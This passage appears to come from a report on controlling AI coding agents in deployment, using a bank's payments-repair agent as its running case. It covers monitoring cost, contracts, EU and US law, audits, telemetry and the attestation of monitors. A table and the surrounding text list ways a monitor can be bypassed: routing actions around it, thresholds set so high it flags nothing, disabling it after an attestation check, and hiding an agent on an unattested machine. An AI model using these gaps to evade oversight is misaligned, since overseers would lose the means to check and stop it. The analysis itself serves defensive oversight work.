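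Our repair agent can wait much longer. Checking its 2,000 daily actions at 170 milliseconds each would take less than six minutes. Even a reasoning classifier that took ten seconds per action (an invented figure) would need about five and a half hours a day, which one processor could handle. Fifty agents would need 278 hours of checking a day, or about twelve processors if each handled one check at a time.

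OpenAI reduces this computing load by using small, fast classifiers to select which content its reasoning classifier examines. Even so, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of the total computing in some of its launches. The bank could do the same by checking ordinary file reads with a simple filter and using the slow classifier only for edits, permissions and network access.

The bank also has to write the policy, test it on past repairs and read the alerts, all for one agent, whereas a developer spreads that work over thousands of customers. This work will probably cost the bank more than the processors.

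### What the customer gains

A bank that runs the model can read everything it writes, including all the reasoning before each answer. A closed endpoint may return only part of that reasoning. If the agent loosened a permission, a reviewer could look up the reason it gave at the time. OpenAI put no direct training pressure on the written reasoning of its gpt-oss models, partly so that people could monitor it. But OpenAI warns that the reasoning of gpt-oss-safeguard can contain invented statements, and an agent's reasoning may as well, so the reviewer should check it against what the agent did.

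The bank also gets access to the model's internal computations. Few banks employ anyone who could interpret them, so this is mostly useful to a firm that can hire a specialist or work with a university.

A fixed version is more immediately useful. The model that repairs the payments program at 3:10 a.m. is the one the bank tested, and no server replaces it during a repair. When a repair goes wrong, engineers can rerun it on the same version to see whether the mistake recurs. But the version's faults also remain, and a bank that depends on it as heavily as DoorDash depends on its most embedded model could need six months to move away from it.

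The bank can keep every record for as long as its own rules allow. A monitor could then connect changes the agent made days apart and read the sandbox's network records alongside them. The bank can do much of this with a hosted model if it runs the harness, but with its own endpoint it doesn't have to negotiate for access to any of the text.

### Faults that one bank can't see

Even complete records from one bank are a small sample. If a model makes a particular dangerous mistake once in 100,000 repairs, and the bank's agent makes a hundred repairs a day, the mistake would turn up about once every 2.7 years. Across fifty such banks, it would turn up about every twenty days.

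With downloaded models, nobody sees all fifty unless the banks arrange it. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* notes that self-hosted models lack the central monitoring and abuse prevention of hosted services. Deliberate misuse is also easier to miss when no one compares records. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, describes campaigns to copy American models. The organisers spread their requests over several providers to avoid detection at any one.

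That advisory also shows that developers of closed models see only part of how their models are used. They see even less when a customer has zero data retention or uses a cloud service that shares no traffic with them. If a bank already using a closed model on Bedrock switches to an open-weight model on its own servers, it loses AWS's checks and AWS's power to suspend access, but little monitoring by the developer.

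Banks could recover part of the wider view by reporting faults to a shared industry body. A useful report would give the exact model version, any fine-tuning, the type of action and whether a control stopped it, but no customer data or source code. The body could then warn every member using the same version. Fine-tuning makes it harder for banks to learn from each other's reports, because a fault at one bank may come from that bank's own training examples.

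Running an open-weight model seems reasonable for our bank if the bank has staff to maintain the server and answer alerts at night, since the sandbox and code review that protect its payments program don't depend on the developer. A firm with two administrators and no night shift would do better to use the same model through a large cloud service, which at least secures the server and can cut off an agent that is attacking someone else.

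## Who must keep the controls running, and who can check?

The bank's staff can switch off most of the controls on its repair agent, and people outside the bank might never notice. A supplier could require the bank by contract to keep them on, and a government could do so by law, but so far neither does much of this. Contracts mostly give the supplier a right to look at the agent's traffic, the EU's main rules for customers don't start until December 2027, and the new US state laws bind only the developers of the largest models.

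### What the contracts require

To use Claude Fable through Google's managed version, the bank must accept Google's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*. By accepting, the bank instructs Google to store and review its prompts and outputs for 30 days, outside the bank's own account. Ansari gives the period as 60 days, based on documentation saved in May, so Google seems to have halved it since.

The addendum overrides any earlier choice the bank made about this data. Resellers have to put equivalent terms in their own contracts and let Google enforce them directly, so the bank can't avoid the review by buying the model through an integrator.

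A single employee can accept these terms for the whole bank. Google Cloud requires consent once per project, from a user with a permission that comes with the platform's administrator role. The engineer who sets up the repair agent may well have that role and not think to ask the legal department. The bank can prevent this by removing the permission or blocking the models.

None of this requires the bank to run a monitor, restrict a sandbox or have anyone on duty at night. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* are similar. They support Anthropic's June retention rule for its covered models and override any zero-data-retention agreement. Anthropic could therefore presumably withdraw the exemptions it granted this year, unless a customer has them in a separate contract.

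The same terms give the bank a financial reason to run its own controls. Anthropic provides beta services "as-is" and limits its liability for them to $1,000 or the customer's fees over the previous 12 months, whichever is less. Self-hosted Managed Agents and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards are both in beta. Unless the bank has negotiated better terms, it could recover at most $1,000 from Anthropic even if a fault in the self-hosted harness cost it a million dollars.

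Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) also covers customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider or reseller. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the customer or slow, suspend or end the customer's access. It doesn't need proof, but it does need some reason for suspicion. A firewall that the bank left open in March would not give Anthropic a reason. A bank that endangers only itself through careless settings may not even have broken the policy.

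| Term | What the customer accepts | What the provider can do | Must the customer run a control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's addendum | Storage and review of prompts and outputs | Ask about a problem, then suspend or end access if the customer doesn't address it | No |
| Anthropic's terms for covered models | Retention and safety review, despite any zero-data-retention agreement | Review the data | No |
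| Anthropic's usage policy | Limits on what people may do with the models | Warn the customer, or slow, suspend or end access | Extra requirements for some high-risk uses |
| Reported eight-hour term for self-hosted Managed Agents | A deadline for acting on a safety risk | Not public | It needs someone who can respond at any hour |

### Eight hours to act

The eight-hour term is the closest thing here to a duty to respond, but it is also the least well documented. Owen takes it from the headline of The New Stack's 13 November report, which refers to a safety risk "in the software". That wording fits a fault in the self-hosted program, such as a security hole, better than one customer's misbehaving agent. But Owen points out that the headline doesn't define a safety risk. It also leaves unclear whether "acting" means installing an update or shutting the agents down, and what happens to a customer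 who misses the deadline. Customers can join the beta only through an Anthropic account team, so the bank should get the answers in writing before it signs.

If a warning arrived at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the bank would have until 2 a.m. on Saturday to act. During those eight hours its agent would take about 667 actions, enough for 33 repairs. Many banks need days to approve a server update, so ours would probably have to stop the agent first and install the update later. Owen suggests choosing a random evening and timing how long the team takes to notice an urgent warning and act on it.

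Anthropic could enforce the deadline against some customers more easily than others. Without remote access to the customer's server, it can't install the update itself or see whether the customer has. If the bank sends its model requests to Anthropic's own API, Anthropic could at least tell from the identifiers attached to them that the agent was still working after eight hours, and could refuse further requests. If the bank uses Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic can't see that the agent is still working and would probably need AWS to cut off access.

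### What EU law requires of customers

The EU's AI Act distinguishes the provider of an AI system, which develops it or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. The provider has more duties, but Article 26 of the Act also gives deployers of high-risk systems several that closely match what AI control needs:

- They must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
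- They must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk.
- They must report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities.
- They must keep the system's automatic logs, where these are under their control, for at least six months.

A night operator who can read an alert at 3:10 a.m. but can't stop the agent wouldn't have the "authority" the requirement calls for. Microsoft keeps Agent 365's activity records for only 30 days, so a customer of that service would need its own copy to cover the six months. Self-hosted Managed Agents keep records long enough by default, since Vonk notes that the server never deletes a session because of its age. But sessions then accumulate until somebody at the bank decides when to delete them.

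The reporting duty would fill a gap in the contracts. A customer that saw an agent cause a serious incident would have to tell the provider, even if the provider had no logs of its own. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay was partly due to a lack of technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems,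 on quality management.

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that obligations already in force continue despite the postponement, including those on developers of general-purpose models. A developer therefore already has duties for a model that a customer can use to screen job applicants, but the customer's duties to supervise the screening don't begin for another year.

Even then, the rules probably won't cover our bank's repair agent. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide, lists high-risk uses such as scoring exams, sorting CVs, assessing credit and running safety components in transport, but it doesn't list repairing software builds. The Act classifies these systems by what people use them for, not by what they can access, so an agent that can change a payments program generally isn't high-risk, even though one that sorts CVs is. This makes the classification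 a poor guide to how much damage an agent could do, though it suits a law meant to protect individuals' health, safety and rights.

A bank in the EU, however, must also follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to financial firms since January 2025 and covers their computer systems whether or not they use AI. Contracts for critical services must let the bank and its regulator inspect the supplier. For the repair agent, this law is likely to matter more than the AI Act.

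The bank's legal obligations can change if it gives the agent a new job. Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that a deployer takes on the provider's obligations if it sells someone else's system under its own name, substantially modifies it, or repurposes it for a high-risk use. If the bank had its agent assess loan applicants, it would need a risk-management process, technical documentation and a formal assessment of whether the system meets the Act's requirements. An integrator could take on the same duties by putting its own name on a high-risk agent. Tightening a sandbox or adding a monitor probably wouldn't count as a substantial modification, so the rule shouldn't discourage customers from doing either.

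### Do the US state laws reach the customer?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law regulating developers of the most capable AI models. California's SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with the heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act requires incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028.

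| Law | Applies from | Whom it binds | Does it cover the bank's repair agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, deployers' duties | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Customers with high-risk systems | Probably not |
| EU AI Act, duties after a change of name, design or purpose | The same dates | Customers and integrators whose changed system is high-risk | Only if the bank gives it a high-risk job |
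| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers of the largest models | No |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Large developers of such models | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Large developers of such models | No |

If the bank fine-tuned an open-weight model on its own past repairs, it wouldn't come under SB 53 either, because the fine-tuning would use only a tiny fraction of that computing.

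The state laws could still affect customers' deployments indirectly, because a developer might have to report a critical safety incident that its agent caused at a customer. But the developer can report only incidents it knows about, and California doesn't require customers to tell the developer about them. If the model runs on another company's cloud or the customer's own servers, the developer may learn of an incident from the news. California's definition also covers only very serious events, such as a loss of control that injures someone, so the agent's faulty rounding line would not qualify.

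Illinois's audits look more promising. An auditor of Anthropic could reasonably ask how many Safety Cases customers had answered and what Anthropic did about the unanswered ones, though the auditor wouldn't inspect the bank's firewall. Whether auditors will ask this depends on how broadly they interpret their task, and the first audits are more than a year away.

### What can an audit confirm?

Since neither contracts nor laws require most of these controls, people who depend on them need a way to check that they are running. Developers' security certificates help little with this. Ansari lists several that Anthropic holds, including SOC 2 Type II, for which an auditor tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. That audit covers Anthropic's systems, not a sandbox that the bank runs.

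An auditor of the bank's agent would start with a list of the controls that should be on, then get the change history of the firewall, the monitor and the repository's review rule. The history would show the firewall being opened in March, with no later reversal. The auditor would then choose some repairs at random and trace each one through the monitor's records, the sandbox's network log and the code review. Finally, the auditor would test the controls directly, for example by trying a forbidden connection and sending a harmless alert at night.

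A larger sample is more likely to include a repair that ran without the monitor. If 1% of the agent's repairs ran without it, a random sample of 60 would have a 45% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance. The agent makes 36,500 repairs a year, so 300 is manageable to check.

But a random sample is useful only if the list of repairs is complete, and the bank supplies the list. The model provider's usage records can help check it. All four providers that Ansari studied count the text that goes in and out with every request, because they charge for it. If the agent makes one request per action, the provider should have counted about 60,000 requests in a month. If the bank's log contains 57,000, the bank has to explain the other 3,000. The comparison needs no prompts or responses, so it should work even with zero data retention. It doesn't work for an open-weight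 model on the bank's own servers, because nobody outside the bank counts the requests.

An audit covers only the past, so one that ends in January can't show that the monitor will be on in March. Yearly audits suit controls that change slowly, such as permission to alter the firewall, but they are a poor way to find a recent monitor failure. The bank also normally chooses and pays the auditor.

### Sharing records while the agent works

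Telemetry, the records that software sends out as it runs, can reveal a failure much sooner. Pogorelec reports that Managed Agents can export its log of every tool call and result through OpenTelemetry, a widely used telemetry standard. Anthropic intends the export for the customer's security team, but the bank could also send a reduced version of the log to its regulator or insurer.

The reduced version could contain four hourly counts: actions the agent took, actions the monitor checked, alerts the monitor raised and alerts somebody opened. The agent takes about 83 actions an hour, so if the monitor had checked none of them, the regulator could tell within the hour that it was off, without any customer data or source code leaving the bank. Fifty banks would send the regulator 1,200 such reports a day, so software would have to compare them and pass on only the unusual ones.

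The bank's own software produces these figures, and a dishonest bank could invent them. It could also alter its detailed records later to match. To make such changes detectable, the bank can attach to each record a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the record's contents and the fingerprint before it. Changing one old record would change every fingerprint after it. If the regulator receives the latest fingerprint each hour, it can detect whether the bank later changes any record made up to that point. It still can't detect an event the bank never recorded.

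So shared telemetry works well against forgetfulness but badly against fraud. It is still worth having, because a bank has little reason to disable its own protection on purpose and many chances to do so by accident.

### How attestation works

Attestation makes lying harder, because the evidence comes from the processor and not from the company that operates it. OpenAI has discussed using it to show customers which monitor reads their transcripts. The bank could use the same technique in the other direction, to show a regulator that the agreed monitor is running at its gateway:

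1. The bank and the regulator agree on the exact monitor program and calculate its fingerprint. A change to even one character would produce a different one.
2. The bank starts the monitor in a protected part of a processor, and the hardware calculates the fingerprint of the program it has loaded.
3. The regulator sends the bank's machine a random number.
4. The processor signs the fingerprint and the random number with a secret key that its manufacturer built in and the bank can't read.
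5. The regulator uses the manufacturer's published certificate to check the signature, and compares the fingerprint with the agreed one.

The random number prevents the bank from replaying an answer it saved when the monitor was last on. If someone has replaced the monitor with a program that approves everything, the fingerprints won't match.

A correct signature proves only that a particular program was loaded on genuine hardware at the time of the check. The monitor could still fail to protect the bank in several ways.

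| What could still be wrong | Why attestation misses it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's actions don't pass through the monitor | The signature covers the program, not the network around it | Give the monitor the only credential that opens the repository |
| The monitor's threshold is so high that it flags nothing | Settings may be in a separate file that the fingerprint doesn't cover | Include the settings in the fingerprint |
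| The monitor approves the faulty rounding line | The agreed program isn't good enough | Test it on past repairs with known faults |
| Nobody reads the alerts | That happens outside the processor | Send test alerts without warning |
| The bank turns the monitor off after the check | The signature describes one moment | Repeat the check every few minutes |
| The processor has a security flaw | The signature depends on the hardware | Install the manufacturer's updates and keep other evidence |

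The first problem is the most serious, because the bank could run a perfect monitor on one machine and its agent on another. The bank can largely solve this by keeping the repository's credential in a store that releases it only to a program that passes attestation. If someone then turns off or replaces the monitor, any program that starts in its place gets no credential, and the agent can no longer submit changes. Programmers will quickly notice that repairs have stopped. An administrator could still create a second credential for the agent, so an auditor should check the repository's list of credentials.

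The hardware for this is on sale. According to Ansari, Google offers protected virtual machines and an attestation service, AWS offers a similar protected environment, and Nvidia supports the technique on its H100 and B200 AI chips. But in May, none of the four providers let customers verify a model request this way through its API. Ansari attributes this to the providers' product decisions, not to missing technology, and estimates that integration would take two to three years. The bank could attest its own monitor without waiting for the providers, since the monitor runs on machines the bank owns or rents, but it would have to do much of the engineering itself.

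### How much of the technology is ready?

Ansari's September taxonomy is the broadest attempt to answer who must keep the controls running and who can check them. It counts fifteen of its twenty mechanisms as ready. Its monitoring mechanisms produce evidence of what a model is doing, verification mechanisms show whether that evidence is trustworthy, and enforcement mechanisms limit what the model can do.

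| Category | In commercial use | Two to three years away | Needs five to ten years of research | Speculative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, such as counting usage and identifying accounts | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Verification, such as attestation and signed records | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Enforcement, such as sandboxes, permission rules and off-switches | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All seven enforcement mechanisms are already in commercial use, but the strongest forms of verification are not, so a company can buy tools to restrict an agent more easily than tools to prove to others that the restrictions are on. Some of the verification mechanisms in the first column also provide fairly weak proof. For example, providers authenticate tool calls within their own services, but Ansari found no provider that lets an outsider verify the whole record independently.

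The ratings come from academic papers and the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and, in less detail, AWS. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the less optimistic rating. "In commercial use" means only that at least one major provider runs the underlying technology. That technology may still be incomplete or easy to defeat when used for governance.

The second rater agreed with Ansari on five of the seven randomly chosen mechanisms. The usual measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without it. Seven mechanisms are too few for either number to mean much. In both disagreements, the second rater was one step more cautious about a mechanism that Ansari counts as ready. Using the second rater's ratings would lower the number of ready mechanisms only from fifteen to thirteen.

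The adversary a mechanism has to work against makes a much bigger difference. Ansari considered four kinds of adversary (the developer, the deployer or integrator, the end user, and someone who fine-tunes the model) at three levels of capability. That gives 240 combinations of mechanism and adversary, of which 154 are relevant. Ansari rated the mechanism adequate in only 38 of these, about a quarter. The finding that fifteen mechanisms are ready assumes that the deployer cooperates and that users aren't highly capable.

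The ratings also assume that a major commercial provider serves the model. A bank that runs an open-weight model itself can't rely on the provider's usage records or account checks, so fewer than fifteen mechanisms are ready for that bank.

Our bank is presumably a cooperative deployer, but cooperation alone doesn't keep a control running. The network team, for example, forgot to close the firewall in March. Ansari's adversaries are people who try to defeat a control, so the ratings don't show how often well-meaning customers leave one off. Hourly tests and shared telemetry would catch most such lapses cheaply, and a regulator could ask for both without waiting for better attestation. But a company that wanted to hide an agent from its regulator could run it on a machine it never submitted for attestation. The regulator would then need other evidence, such as purchase records or a whistleblower,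 to learn that the machine existed.
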